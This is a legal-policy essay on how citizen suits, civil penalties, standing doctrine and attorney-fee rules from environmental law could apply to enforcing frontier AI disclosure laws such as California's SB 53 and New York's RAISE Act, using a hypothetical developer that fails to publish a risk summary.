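If the Sacramento group sued Northmoor while the risk summary was still missing, and won, the judge could order Northmoor to pay a civil penalty. Under the Clean Water Act, the whole penalty goes to the US Treasury. This rule discourages people from suing for profit, but it also let defendants argue that a plaintiff who gains nothing from a penalty has no standing to ask for one. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in 1998, in a case about overdue disclosure forms, but rejected it in 2000, in a case about continuing pollution.

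### How judges set the amount

The Clean Water Act sets a maximum penalty for each day of violation and tells the judge what to consider in choosing the actual figure. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc* (2000), Justice Ginsburg quotes the list:

- the seriousness of the violations
- any economic benefit the violator gained from them
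- its history of such violations
- its good-faith efforts to comply
- the economic impact of the penalty on the violator
- "such other matters as justice may require"

Some judges start from the maximum penalty and work down, while others start from the violator's economic benefit and adjust it. The economic benefit deserves the most weight, because a company that keeps part of what it saved by polluting is still better off than a competitor that paid to comply.

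The trial court found that Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995 and had gained $1,092,581 by not complying. It set the penalty at $405,800, or about $830 per violation. Even with the $100,000 from the South Carolina settlement, Laidlaw paid only 46 percent of its gain. The court reasoned that the "total deterrent effect" was enough because the company had spent heavily on its own lawyers and would have to reimburse much of the plaintiffs' legal costs. But a company's legal bills depend partly on how hard it fights, so this reasoning gave Laidlaw some credit for fighting the suit.

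Other penalties have also been far below the maximum. The judge in the Simkins case charged the paper mill $1,000 a day for its missing reports when the law allowed $10,000, and Gwaltney's original penalty was 19 percent of the maximum.

California's SB 53 gives judges much less guidance than the Clean Water Act does, because the penalty depends only on "the severity of the violation". A judge might count a developer's profit or its earlier breaches as part of severity, but SB 53 doesn't require it. New York uses the same test and adds a higher maximum for later violations. Either state could copy the Clean Water Act's list of penalty factors in one sentence.

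### When the money goes to a project instead

Plaintiffs often want penalty money to go toward repairing the harm they sued over. In the Simkins case, the Sierra Club asked the judge to send the penalty to Maryland for cleaning up the Chesapeake Bay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. About $52,000 of it would have paid for a survey of pollution in the riverbed. The judge did not say where the money should go.

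Courts have since held that they can't redirect a Clean Water Act penalty away from the Treasury. In 1990, the Third Circuit reversed a New Jersey judge who had put one into a trust fund for environmental projects. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Smithfield Foods, Inc* (1997) summarizes a similar ruling in the government's suit against Gwaltney's parent company, which owed $12.6 million. The judge held that the penalty was public money, which must go to the Treasury unless Congress specifies otherwise.

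Section 304(g) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, sends penalties from citizen suits to a special Treasury fund that pays for EPA's air enforcement. After asking for EPA's view, the judge may instead order the violator to spend up to $100,000 per case on projects that benefit public health or the environment.

Settlements leave more room, because a company that settles before a court finds it liable has not yet incurred a penalty. The Ninth Circuit relied on this distinction in 1990, when it let a company settle a citizen suit by paying environmental groups. The government has also used such projects in its own settlements, but the Justice Department's policy on them keeps changing:

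- **2017:** Attorney General Sessions restricted settlement payments to third parties.
- **2020:** The department's environmental division stopped including environmental projects in settlements with private companies.
- **2021 and 2022:** The division withdrew that policy, and Attorney General Garland then allowed third-party payments again under new guidelines.
- **2025:** Attorney General Bondi reinstated the ban in February, with limited exceptions.

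These policies bind the department's own lawyers, not private plaintiffs. But the Clean Water Act gives the department 45 days to review a proposed consent judgment in a citizen suit, so it can also object to a project in that settlement. An AI law should state whether a judge or a settlement may direct money to safety work, because otherwise the answer may change with each attorney general.

### The overdue forms in Chicago

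The Steel Company, a small manufacturer in Chicago, had to file EPCRA's annual forms on the hazardous chemicals it stored and released. It had filed none since the first deadlines in 1988. In 1995, Citizens for a Better Environment notified the company, EPA and the Illinois authorities of the violations. The company then filed all the overdue forms, and EPA took no action. When the waiting period ended, the group sued and asked for penalties of $25,000 a day.

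The lower courts had argued about whether EPCRA lets citizens sue over late forms that a company has since filed. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) on standing instead. Justice Scalia's opinion rests on five premises:

1. A federal court can hear a plaintiff only if the relief she requests would probably remedy her own injury.
2. The group's injury was that it got the information late. Scalia assumed, without deciding, that this was enough of an injury.
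3. The company had filed the forms before the suit, and the group did not allege that it was likely to break the law again.
4. The penalties would go to the Treasury, so they would not compensate the group for the delay.
5. Everyone shares an interest in seeing the law enforced, so satisfying that interest does not remedy anyone's particular injury.

The group therefore had no standing to seek penalties. Scalia then rejected its other requests. A declaration that the company had broken the law would be "worthless to all the world", since nobody disputed the point. An order letting the group inspect the company's records could only prevent future violations, and the group had not alleged that any were coming. Reimbursement of its legal costs would benefit the group, but a plaintiff can't create standing by suing for the cost of the suit.

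The federal government supported the group on one point, arguing that courts should presume a company will violate the law again if it complied only because someone threatened to sue. Courts do presume this when a defendant stops violating the law after the plaintiff has filed suit. Scalia refused to extend the presumption to a company that had stopped before the suit, because a plaintiff must have standing on the day she sues.

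In *Steel Company v. Citizens for Better Environment*, all nine justices agreed that the group should lose. O'Connor (1998) added that a court order might well have remedied the injury if the group had alleged a continuing or imminent violation. Justices Stevens and Ginsburg would have decided the case on EPCRA's wording, without addressing the Constitution.

The Simkins case also concerned missing reports, but there the plaintiffs won a penalty. The main difference was that Simkins did not file its first adequate report until almost three months after the Sierra Club sued, while the Steel Company filed its forms before the suit.

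### The neighbors of the North Tyger River

Laidlaw was still exceeding its mercury limit when Friends of the Earth sued in June 1992, and it exceeded the limit 13 more times before the judgment, most recently in January 1995. The trial judge refused to issue an injunction because the company had substantially complied since August 1992, so the penalty was the only relief the plaintiffs won. The Fourth Circuit then ordered the case dismissed because it read *Steel Co.* to mean that a penalty paid to the government could not remedy the plaintiffs' injury.

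The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Writing for the majority, Ginsburg first considered whether anyone had been hurt. The trial court had found no proof that the mercury harmed the river or anyone's health. But several members of the plaintiff groups swore that they would fish, swim or picnic there if they were not worried about the discharges. One said her home had lost value. Ginsburg held that plaintiffs must show injury to themselves, not to the environment, and that the members' fears were reasonable while the company was violating its permit.

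Ginsburg then turned to the penalty. Plaintiffs must have standing for each kind of relief they seek, so the neighbors' standing to seek an injunction was not enough. She reasoned that a penalty gives a polluter a financial reason to stop and not start again. If the pollution is continuing and injures the plaintiffs, a penalty that stops it helps them, no matter who receives the money. In *Steel Co.*, the violations had already ended, so a penalty could not help the plaintiff in this way.

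The Justice Department had made a similar argument eleven years earlier in its Simkins brief, which gave the best reason to accept it. An injunction also depends on the threat of a fine, because a judge can hold a company that disobeys in contempt and make it pay the Treasury. Nobody doubts that an injunction can help the plaintiff, so a penalty can help the plaintiff even if the money goes to the Treasury.

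Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. He thought the evidence of injury was very thin. Kenneth Curtis had sworn that he would like to fish in the river if it were not polluted, but he admitted under questioning that he had not been there since he was "a kid" and that pollution was not why he had stopped going. Another member had visited the river only twice. The trial judge had called standing "an awfully close call".

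Scalia's larger objection was that a private plaintiff should get a remedy fitted to her own injury, while a public penalty punishes the violator on everyone's behalf. He cited a 1973 case in which a mother wanted Texas to prosecute her child's father for failing to pay support. The Court had ruled that she could not sue because a prosecution might not lead him to pay. By Ginsburg's logic, Scalia argued, an accident victim who feared another accident could demand damages for all the other victims too, since that would also deter the defendant. He added that a company already knows penalties are available, so the claim that imposing one will deter it further is speculative.

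Ginsburg answered that a threat deters only if people believe someone will carry it out, and that a company that has paid once will hesitate to pollute again. She is more persuasive than Scalia on this point. His doubts about the witnesses are harder to answer, and they matter for AI because a plaintiff there may not be able to point to anything comparable to staying away from a polluted river.

Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion accepted that a penalty's deterrent effect could be "so insubstantial or so remote" that it would not support standing, but it did not define that limit. Justice Kennedy joined the opinion but left open whether the Constitution lets private people seek public fines at all, a question xAI raised in 2026.

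### A federal version of SB 53

*Steel Co.* is the nearest precedent for a citizen suit under a federal version of SB 53, because the law in that case also required companies to disclose information about dangers. Under either law, a company can end the violation by handing over a document. If Northmoor posted its missing summary before the group sued, and nothing suggested that it would omit the next one, a federal court would have to dismiss the claim for penalties.

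Congress could not avoid this limit by changing the statute's verb, because *Steel Co.* interprets the Constitution. The widest of the three wordings considered earlier, which covers violations that have ended, would overcome only the statutory limit in *Gwaltney*. A federal court could hear a suit under that wording only if the violation was continuing or likely to recur, or if the suit offered the plaintiff something more than a penalty paid to the Treasury. State courts set their own standing rules, so the same wording could allow more suits if a state law used it.

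Even if the summary was still missing, the Sacramento group would have to show that someone was hurt by not having it. In *Steel Co.*, the Court left open whether a plaintiff is injured when she can't get information that the law entitles her to, though Scalia suggested that having "a particular plan for its use" might help. Three months later, in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins*, the Court held that voters were injured when they could not get financial information that, on their reading of the law, a political group had to publish. The legal scholar Healy notes that in *Laidlaw* the Court followed the broader view of injury in *Akins* and rejected Scalia's narrower one. But in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court required plaintiffs who had not received information in the proper form to show that this had caused them some further harm.

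The best plaintiff would therefore be someone who needed the summary to make a decision. A hospital's security director might have to decide whether to allow Northmoor's model on the hospital's network, and could explain what she would have checked in the summary. A member of the public who only wanted to read it would have a weaker case. Fear that the model might help someone build a weapon would probably not be enough either, since millions of people could claim the same fear and none of them is especially exposed to the danger, as people living downstream of a polluter are.

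An outsider cannot make this argument about the confidential internal-use summaries and incident reports, because she was not entitled to read them. She would have to show that a late report exposed her to some other harm.

A penalty that is too small could also create a standing problem. If Congress copied California's maximum of $1 million, a very large developer could argue that the sum was too small to change its behavior, and so fell below the limit Ginsburg left undefined. Northmoor, for example, earns $1 million in less than five hours. A plaintiff could avoid the argument by also seeking an order to comply, which is another reason for the statute to authorize such orders.

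### Ninety days without a document

Suppose California has adopted the 30-day wait for missing documents. The group sues on May 5, 2027, and Northmoor posts the summary on May 30, 90 days after releasing the model. The violation was still going on when the group sued, so the judge can impose a penalty.

Under the Clean Water Act, each day of a violation can be penalized. Congress raised the daily maximum from $10,000 to $25,000 in 1987, and EPA adjusts it for inflation. In January 2025, EPA set it at $68,445, which makes the maximum for a 90-day violation $6,160,050.

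The AI laws do not set daily penalties for breaches of the six duties. New York probably left them out deliberately, since its *S. 8828* sets a daily penalty for a missing registration statement. Other New York legislation also sets daily penalties for missing documents. Under *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103*, a social media company that fails to post its terms of service owes up to $15,000 per violation per day.

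The table gives the maximum penalty for a document missing for 90 days and compares it with the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers.

| Rule | Maximum after 90 days | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, $68,445 a day | $6,160,050 | 1.23% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1,000,000 | 0.20% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1,000,000 | 0.20% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3,000,000 | 0.60% |
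| RAISE Act, missing registration statement, $1,000 a day | $90,000 | 0.02% |
| New York social media law, $15,000 a day | $1,350,000 | 0.27% |

For Northmoor, with four times the threshold revenue, each share is a quarter of the one shown. The Clean Water Act's maximum exceeds SB 53's on the 15th day of a violation and New York's higher maximum on the 44th. A social media company that posts its terms of service 90 days late can owe more than an AI developer whose first violation is being 90 days late with its summary of catastrophic risks.

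The gap would be smaller in practice. The Clean Water Act penalty for 90 days would be about $616,000 if a judge used the same fraction of the maximum as in Simkins, or about $1.2 million with the fraction from Gwaltney. But a judge applying SB 53 would presumably also reserve the maximum for the worst cases, and a first missing summary is unlikely to be one of them.

An attorney general could argue that each day without the document is a new violation, though neither law says so. A court would be unlikely to agree because the total penalties would be so large. For a 90-day delay, the maximum would be $90 million in California and $268 million in New York, more than half the annual revenue of a company at the threshold. A legislature that wants to penalize delay should set a much smaller amount and state that it applies daily.

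California recently made a similar change in housing law. Previously, courts could fine a city for violating state housing law only after ordering it to comply and waiting at least 60 days. Under SB 1037, the penalty is $10,000 to $50,000 a month from the day the violation began (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on Legislation Authorizing Additional Civil Penalties*), so a city no longer saves money by waiting for a court order.

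A daily rate would also address one of the industry's complaints. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) records that three business groups objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. The $1 million is a maximum, so a judge can already impose less for a minor error, but the developer can't know in advance how much less. At $25,000 a day, a developer would owe at most $25,000 for a document one day late, $2.25 million after 90 days and about $9.1 million after a year.

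Penalties counted by the day work better for missing documents than for broken promises about testing. Northmoor skipped its outside test once, before the release, and a court might count that as one day. For such breaches, a legislature could set the maximum penalty at $1 million or the developer's gain from the breach, whichever is larger. Proving the gain would take expert evidence, as it did against Laidlaw, but a developer could no longer release early knowing that the penalty would be at most $1 million.

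### Who should get the money

Because citizens receive no share of the penalty, most plaintiffs sue for other reasons, but some still sue often. Phillis (2026) reports in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* that Tennessee Riverkeeper had brought 31 suits under the Clean Water Act since 2010. Lawyers for its latest defendant, a town of about 19,000 people, complain that unelected activists have repeatedly forced others to spend money defending themselves. A group with a strong mission and steady donors can evidently sue about twice a year without a bounty, but a person or small group without such support may never sue.

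California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, gives private plaintiffs a quarter of any penalty as a bounty. Businesses have long complained about lawyers who search for missing warnings and then demand a settlement. A bounty in an AI law would reward similar searches of developers' websites, although officials could easily find a missing summary without help.

A share of the penalty might also persuade an insider such as Northmoor's engineer to sue. But a quarter of SB 53's maximum penalty is $250,000, and a well-paid engineer might not give up her career for that, especially since she could lose the case.

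Under the standing cases, a federal plaintiff who sues for a reward may have standing over a violation that has ended, even when one who seeks nothing for herself does not. Scalia wrote in *Steel Co.* that penalties might count as redress if the violator paid them to the plaintiff. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), he wrote for the Court that a qui tam plaintiff has standing because Congress has assigned her part of the government's claim.

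A legislature could also put the money into a fund for AI safety testing. The federal rule about the Treasury does not bind California, and SB 53 does not specify where its penalties go. The Act already provides for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster meant to support AI research and safety testing. The state's Government Operations Agency estimated that setting up the project would cost it $2.5 million, less than three maximum penalties. A judge could also order that Northmoor's penalty be spent on an independent test of the model it released without one, much as the Sierra Club wanted Simkins's penalty to be spent on a survey of the riverbed.

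The main objection to a fund is that it gives its recipients a stake in suing. Few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them may also advise the groups that sue or bring suits themselves. A nonprofit that expected a grant from the fund would in effect be suing for a bounty. Officials can have a similar stake. *Cal. Pub. Resources Code § 42488.3*, which enforces California's right-to-repair law, gives penalties to whichever public office brought the case.

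Drafters can reduce the conflict by barring a plaintiff and its affiliates from grants for several years after a suit, and by having an agency uninvolved in the litigation choose the recipients. Penalty income would still be unpredictable, and a testing program that depended on it would run short whenever developers obeyed the law. A charge on all large developers, like the one that funds New York's new office, could pay for testing every year, with penalties as an occasional supplement.

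## Who pays the lawyers and experts

A citizen plaintiff gets no share of the penalty, so a suit costs her money even if she wins unless the law makes someone else pay her lawyers. By default, each side in an American court pays its own lawyers whatever the result, which is known as the American rule, while in England the loser usually pays. The Supreme Court followed the American rule as early as 1796, when it struck $1,600 in lawyers' fees from a judgment.

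### The Alaska pipeline

In March 1970, three environmental groups sued to stop the Secretary of the Interior from approving an oil pipeline across Alaska. They won on appeal in 1973 because the oil companies wanted a wider strip of federal land than a 1920 law allowed. Congress then changed the law, and the companies built the pipeline.

The groups' lawyers had spent 4,455 hours on the case, more than two years of full-time work for one person. No statute entitled the groups to recover fees, but the court of appeals ordered the pipeline company, Alyeska, to pay half of a reasonable fee because the groups had acted as a "private attorney general" in enforcing a law that protected everyone. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to two. Justice White's opinion in *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society* (1975) held that only Congress could make such a large exception to the American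 rule.

Congress had already made that exception for citizen suits in the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972. California's legislature made a much broader one in 1977, when it adopted the private attorney general theory in section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure.

### Two fee clauses

Under the Clean Air Act, a judge may award the costs of litigation "to any party, whenever the court determines such award is appropriate" (U.S. Code). The Clean Water Act's clause was almost the same until 1987, when Congress limited awards to a "prevailing or substantially prevailing party". EPCRA, the chemical disclosure law, also has the stricter wording.

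A fee award is "appropriate" only if the party receiving it had at least some success. The U.S. Supreme Court set this limit in *Ruckelshaus v. Sierra Club* (1983). A court of appeals had awarded fees to environmental groups that lost on every issue, because it found their arguments helpful. The Supreme Court called this "a radical departure" from fee-shifting principles.

Both clauses expressly cover expert witness fees. This wording matters because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991) that a civil-rights law providing for "a reasonable attorney's fee" did not cover expert fees.

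A company that wins is also a "party", but courts rarely make citizens pay its lawyers. They apply a test from *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. EEOC* (1978), an employment case, and make a losing plaintiff pay only if her suit was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. A suit does not meet that test just because the plaintiff ran out of money. California Attorney's Fees' *Prevailing Party/Sanctions/Special Fee Shifting Statute* describes a Clean Water Act case that the plaintiffs dropped because it had become too expensive. The judge refused to award the defendant its fees.

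### How a judge works out the award

To calculate the fee award, the judge multiplies the hours the lawyers reasonably spent by the hourly rate that lawyers of similar skill charge in the local market. The market rate applies even if the plaintiff's lawyers work for a nonprofit at a lower salary. The judge leaves out duplicated work and time spent on separate claims that failed.

Suppose the Sacramento group takes Northmoor to trial under a California citizen-suit section. It proves that the company skipped the outside biological test but loses a separate claim about a false statement. Assume that:

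- a senior lawyer worked 400 hours at $600 an hour
- a junior lawyer worked 800 hours at $350 an hour
- 50 of the senior lawyer's hours and 150 of the junior's went into the failed claim

The full bill is $520,000. Without the hours on the failed claim, the award is 350 × $600 plus 650 × $350, or $437,500.

Lawyers who are paid only if they win may think their normal fee too little. With a one-in-two chance of winning, they can expect to earn half their normal rate on average. To make up for that, a judge in Vermont added 25 percent to the fee in a citizen suit over a landfill. The Supreme Court disallowed the bonus in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), which covers both the Clean Water Act and the hazardous-waste law. Justice Scalia reasoned that the hours and the rate already reflect the difficulty of a case, and that paying extra for the remaining risk would encourage weak suits along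 with strong ones. Lawyers with a one-in-five chance of winning would need five times the normal fee for each win to earn their normal rate on average.

California judges may still add a bonus for risk. If the judge in Northmoor's case multiplied the fee by 1.5, the award would be $656,250.

### Experts on frontier models

The group would need no expert to prove that the risk summary was missing, but it would need experts on the test. Northmoor might argue that some other test was just as good, and the penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation, so the judge would want to know what the specialists might have found. If two experts each spent 500 hours on the case at $450 an hour, and computing and laboratory work cost another $100,000, the experts' bill would be $550,000, more than the lawyers' award before any bonus. The bill and the award would total $987,500, almost as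 much as the largest penalty SB 53 allows for one breach.

California's general fee rule, section 1021.5, would not cover experts' fees. In *Olson v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2008), the state's supreme court held that the section covers only lawyers' fees. A group that sues could ask the judge to appoint an expert, whose fee the winner can recover as an ordinary court cost, but the group would then lose control over which expert the court hears. A drafter can avoid the problem by copying the Clean Water Act's phrase "including reasonable attorney and expert witness fees".

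### When the defendant gives in first

Many defendants comply before the judge rules. Under the catalyst rule, a plaintiff recovers fees if her suit caused the defendant to do what she asked, even without a judgment. Federal appeals courts widely accepted this rule until 2001.

That year the Supreme Court decided *Buckhannon*, a suit by a company that ran care homes in West Virginia. The state required residents to be capable of "self-preservation", or getting themselves out of danger, and the company argued that this violated federal housing and disability laws. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Is ‘Catalyst Theory’ of Attorney Fees Still Alive?* recounts that the legislature repealed the requirement during the suit and the trial judge dismissed the case as moot. The company asked for fees as the "prevailing party", but the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. It held that a party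 prevails only when a court changes the legal relationship between the two sides, through a judgment or a consent decree.

*Buckhannon* did not settle what happens under the Clean Air Act, which does not use the phrase "prevailing party." The Sierra Club and a New York group had challenged EPA's practice of extending a deadline for state permit programs. EPA settled six days before its brief was due and agreed to stop. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Tatel (2003) awarded the groups their fees under a clause modeled on the citizen-suit fee provision. He relied on a 1970 Senate report, which explained that judges could award costs when a defendant "abated a violation" before the verdict. The Supreme Court had treated that report as authoritative in *Ruckelshaus*, and Tatel acknowledged that without that discussion he would have started from the presumption against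 fee awards. The U.S. Department of Justice objected in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, but the ruling stands.

The words Congress added in 1987 make the same result much harder to reach under the Clean Water Act. In *Sanitary Board of the City of Charleston, West Virginia v. Pruitt*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2018) refused fees to a city utility that had sued EPA to force a decision on a copper standard. EPA made the decision after the utility sued, but no court had ordered it to. The judge cited appeals courts that had read "substantially prevailing" the same way. The Eleventh Circuit has been less categorical. According to *The Positive Effect Escape*, the court considered the catalyst theory in a Clean Water Act case about polluted canal water in Florida, then denied fees because the suit had prompted a new rule that hurt the plaintiffs.

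### A temporary win earns nothing

Virginia had suspended the driver's licenses of the plaintiffs in *Lackey v. Stinnie*, a 2025 U.S. Supreme Court case, because they had not paid court fines. In December 2018, a federal judge found that they were likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that lasts until trial. Virginia repealed the law in April 2020, before trial, and the case became moot.

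The Court denied the drivers fees by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, and that a party prevails only if a judge both changes the parties' relationship and makes that change permanent. Justice Jackson dissented, noting that the order had let the drivers use the roads for 16 months and that eleven courts of appeals had allowed fees for at least some preliminary injunctions. The case concerned a civil-rights statute, but courts tend to give "prevailing party" the same meaning across statutes, so a Clean Water Act plaintiff who wins only a preliminary injunction would probably be denied fees too.

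The majority's reasoning is weakest in disclosure cases. Suppose a judge orders Northmoor to publish its risk summary while the case is pending, and Northmoor then ends the case by withdrawing the model. The disclosure can't be undone, so the group has won everything it asked for through a court order, yet under *Lackey* it is owed nothing. It may also have had to post a bond to get the order, since both environmental clauses allow judges to require one.

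The drivers had warned that defendants would give in strategically, just before losing. Roberts considered this speculative. He noted that a claim for damages keeps a case alive after the defendant changes course, and that defendants who stop must show they will not start again. He added that Congress can write a catalyst rule, as it did in the Freedom of Information Act, which can entitle a requester to fees after a "voluntary or unilateral change in position by the agency."

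### California and New York

Section 1021.5 lets a California judge award lawyers' fees to a "successful party" whose suit enforced an important right affecting the public interest. The suit must have significantly benefited the public or a large group of people, and the need for private enforcement and its cost must make an award appropriate. The section applies to every kind of case, so a judge could award fees to a group that sued under a citizen-suit amendment to SB 53 even if the amendment had no fee clause.

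California also kept the catalyst rule. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), buyers sued over a pickup truck that the company had marketed as able to tow 6,400 pounds when it could tow only 2,000. The company offered to buy the trucks back, which left nothing for a trial to decide. The California Supreme Court voted four to three not to follow *Buckhannon*, but it set conditions. The suit must have been a substantial cause of the relief the plaintiffs mainly wanted. It must have had merit and succeeded because the defendant feared losing, not because the defendant wanted to avoid the expense of a trial. The plaintiffs must also have made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing. A notice letter followed by a waiting period should normally meet the last condition.

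New York has no equivalent of section 1021.5. Its highest court confirmed in *Hooper Associates v. AGS Computers* (1989) that a winner cannot recover legal fees unless an agreement, a statute or a court rule provides for them. The state's Equal Access to Justice Act covers some suits against the state, so it would not help a group suing a developer. If New York added a citizen suit to the RAISE Act without a fee clause, a group that won would still have to pay its own lawyers.

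| Law | Lawyers | Experts | Fees if the defendant complies after the suit begins | Bonus for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | Yes | Yes | Usually only with a judgment or consent decree | No |
| Clean Air Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Tatel's reading | No |
| California section 1021.5 | Yes | No | Yes, on *Graham*'s conditions | Yes |
| New York, with no fee clause | No | No | No | No |

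### Northmoor posts the summary

Suppose again that the group sues on May 5, 2027, over the missing summary alone, and Northmoor posts it on May 30. The group's lawyer has spent 60 hours on the case at $600 an hour, or $36,000.

Under section 1021.5, the judge could award the $36,000, since the suit evidently prompted Northmoor to publish. Under a clause like the Clean Water Act's, if citizens could seek only an order to comply, Northmoor's publication of the summary would probably end the case and the group would recover nothing. If they could also seek a penalty, the case would continue, because complying after the suit is filed does not cancel a penalty for the earlier days. The group could then win a penalty at judgment and become a prevailing party.

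Penalties therefore partly substitute for a catalyst rule, but wastefully. To collect $36,000, the lawyer would have to keep litigating for months over a document that is already public, and Northmoor might have to pay for those months too. She might instead insist on a consent decree before dropping the case, even if her client would have been content with the summary. Northmoor could also offer to publish if the group gave up its fees. The Supreme Court allowed a similar bargain in *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986).

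Even under California's rule, the group collects no fees if Northmoor posts the summary during the waiting period, because then there is no suit. Many disclosure breaches would end at this stage, so a diligent watchdog could spend a year getting documents published without earning any fees. Donors would have to pay for most of its work. A catalyst rule would at least cover cases where the developer ignored the group's letter and complied only after the group sued.

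A legislature that wants this result should say so in the statute, especially in New York, where judges might follow *Buckhannon*:

> The court may award reasonable attorney and expert fees to a plaintiff who obtains a judgment, a consent decree or a preliminary order, or whose suit was a substantial cause of the developer's compliance, if the claim had merit.

### Fees in California's existing AI laws

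SB 53 already allows attorney's fees for one kind of private plaintiff, a covered employee who wins a retaliation case. If Northmoor fired its engineer for reporting the skipped test, the award would cover her lawyers' work to prove the retaliation, but not work to make the company run the test.

California's Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots that children use. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and the relevant duties take effect on July 1, 2027. Operators must, for example, have a protocol for users at risk of suicide and take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence. According to Mondaq (2026), a child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can sue for damages, a court order and attorney's fees. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which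 the law does not define. No private party can sue over a technical violation that harms no child.

A citizen suit requires no damage of that kind. A frontier AI law is meant to prevent catastrophes, so requiring a victim before anyone can sue would defeat its purpose. Under a rule like the one in Adam's Law, no one could sue over Northmoor's missing summary. Still, the two California provisions show that the legislature will shift fees in AI laws when it has a particular plaintiff in mind.

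### The objection that fees breed trivial suits

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025), argues that private lawyers should not enforce AI laws on behalf of people who have not been hurt. It contends that lawyers who can make money by enforcing rules look for technical violations and settle for sums that mostly benefit themselves. Its main examples come from class actions. Under the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, a consumer can collect up to $1,500 per message, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before.

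Those suits pay well because the lawyers take a share of thousands of small awards, which a citizen suit doesn't offer. Another of their examples is closer to a citizen suit. Under the part of the Americans with Disabilities Act that covers hotels and shops, a private plaintiff can win a court order and legal fees but no damages, much as she could in a citizen suit without penalties. One woman still filed more than 600 suits in five years over the websites of hotels where she had no plans to stay. Some state laws add damages, which explains part of the number of these cases, but the prospect of fees can support serial litigation.

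The defendants under an AI law would be large frontier developers that can afford a trial, unlike the small businesses Goldberg and Hansen describe, which settle because they can't. There are few such developers, and each has only a few major releases a year, so a lawyer would soon run out of missing summaries to sue over. The greater danger is a dispute over whether a summary is detailed enough, because a developer may pay to avoid being the first test case.

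**Review of settlements** addresses this most directly. The Clean Water Act's 45-day federal review covers proposed consent judgments, but not a private payment made after a notice letter. California's Proposition 65, the toxic-warning law, goes further by requiring plaintiffs to report settlements to the Attorney General, and a judge asked to approve one must find the legal fees reasonable. An AI law should require the same for any payment a developer makes in return for a promise not to sue. Under that rule, the public would know if Northmoor paid the group $50,000 and still published no summary.

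**Limiting fees to material violations** would remove the reward for finding small mistakes. Northmoor's missing risk summary would carry fees, but a missing list of supported languages would not. Lawyers could spend months arguing over whether a violation is material, so the statute should list the violations that carry fees. The legislature could also set a fixed fee, say $15,000, for cases in which the developer supplies a missing document within 14 days of the suit. That would cover reading the report and preparing a short complaint, and neither side would gain much by prolonging the case.

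The *Christiansburg* test for when losing plaintiffs must pay the defendant's fees is a reasonable deterrent to frivolous suits. Making every losing plaintiff pay would go too far, because Northmoor could spend several million dollars on its defense, and a small nonprofit could not risk that bill even with a strong claim. A group with no assets, however, may be unable to pay the fees awarded against it for a frivolous suit. Proposition 65 addresses part of this problem before suit by requiring the plaintiff to certify, with her notice, that she has consulted someone with relevant expertise and has a reasonable case. An AI law could require the same certificate when the alleged breach is a skipped test or a false statement. When the alleged breach is a missing document, a link to the developer's website is enough evidence.

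## Whether the executive can stop a citizen suit, and what changes under state law

Waiting periods, bars and fee rules are relevant only if a legislature may let private people enforce a public law. In 2026, xAI and the US Justice Department told a Mississippi court that the federal Constitution forbids this, or allows it only if the government can end the suit whenever it chooses. Both relied on the Article II objection, that only the President and his officers may enforce federal law on the public's behalf. The judge rejected it in October, and the government is trying to appeal. The outcome matters a great deal for a federal frontier AI law but much less for a citizen suit written into SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because Article II does not govern how a state enforces its own statutes.

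### The argument, step by step

Article II gives "the executive Power" to the President and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The objection's first premise is that a lawsuit to punish a breach of public law is a use of that power. Two Supreme Court decisions support this premise, though both concerned government agencies rather than private plaintiffs. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that election commissioners, some of whom Congress had appointed, could not bring civil enforcement suits, because suing to enforce the law is an executive task. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it described seeking heavy penalties on behalf of the United States as "a quintessentially executive power".

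In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accepts that private people may enforce federal statutes when they seek something for themselves, such as back pay under civil rights law. But it argues that anyone who seeks a civil penalty is pressing the government's claim rather than their own, because the money goes to the Treasury.

This part of the argument conflicts with *Laidlaw*, where the Supreme Court held that a penalty can protect the plaintiff by deterring the polluter. The department concedes that a trial judge must follow *Laidlaw*, but it has reserved the right to argue in a higher court that the decision was wrong.

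The department's argument has some historical support. Early Congresses passed laws that let a private informer sue for a penalty and keep part of it, and the full Fifth Circuit relied on that tradition in *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital* (2001) when it upheld the qui tam provisions of the False Claims Act. The department says nobody has found a founding-era law that let a citizen sue for a penalty payable only to the Treasury. If that distinction is sound, a suit brought for profit is easier to defend constitutionally than one that gains the plaintiff nothing, and it is strange to infer that from a duty to execute the laws faithfully.

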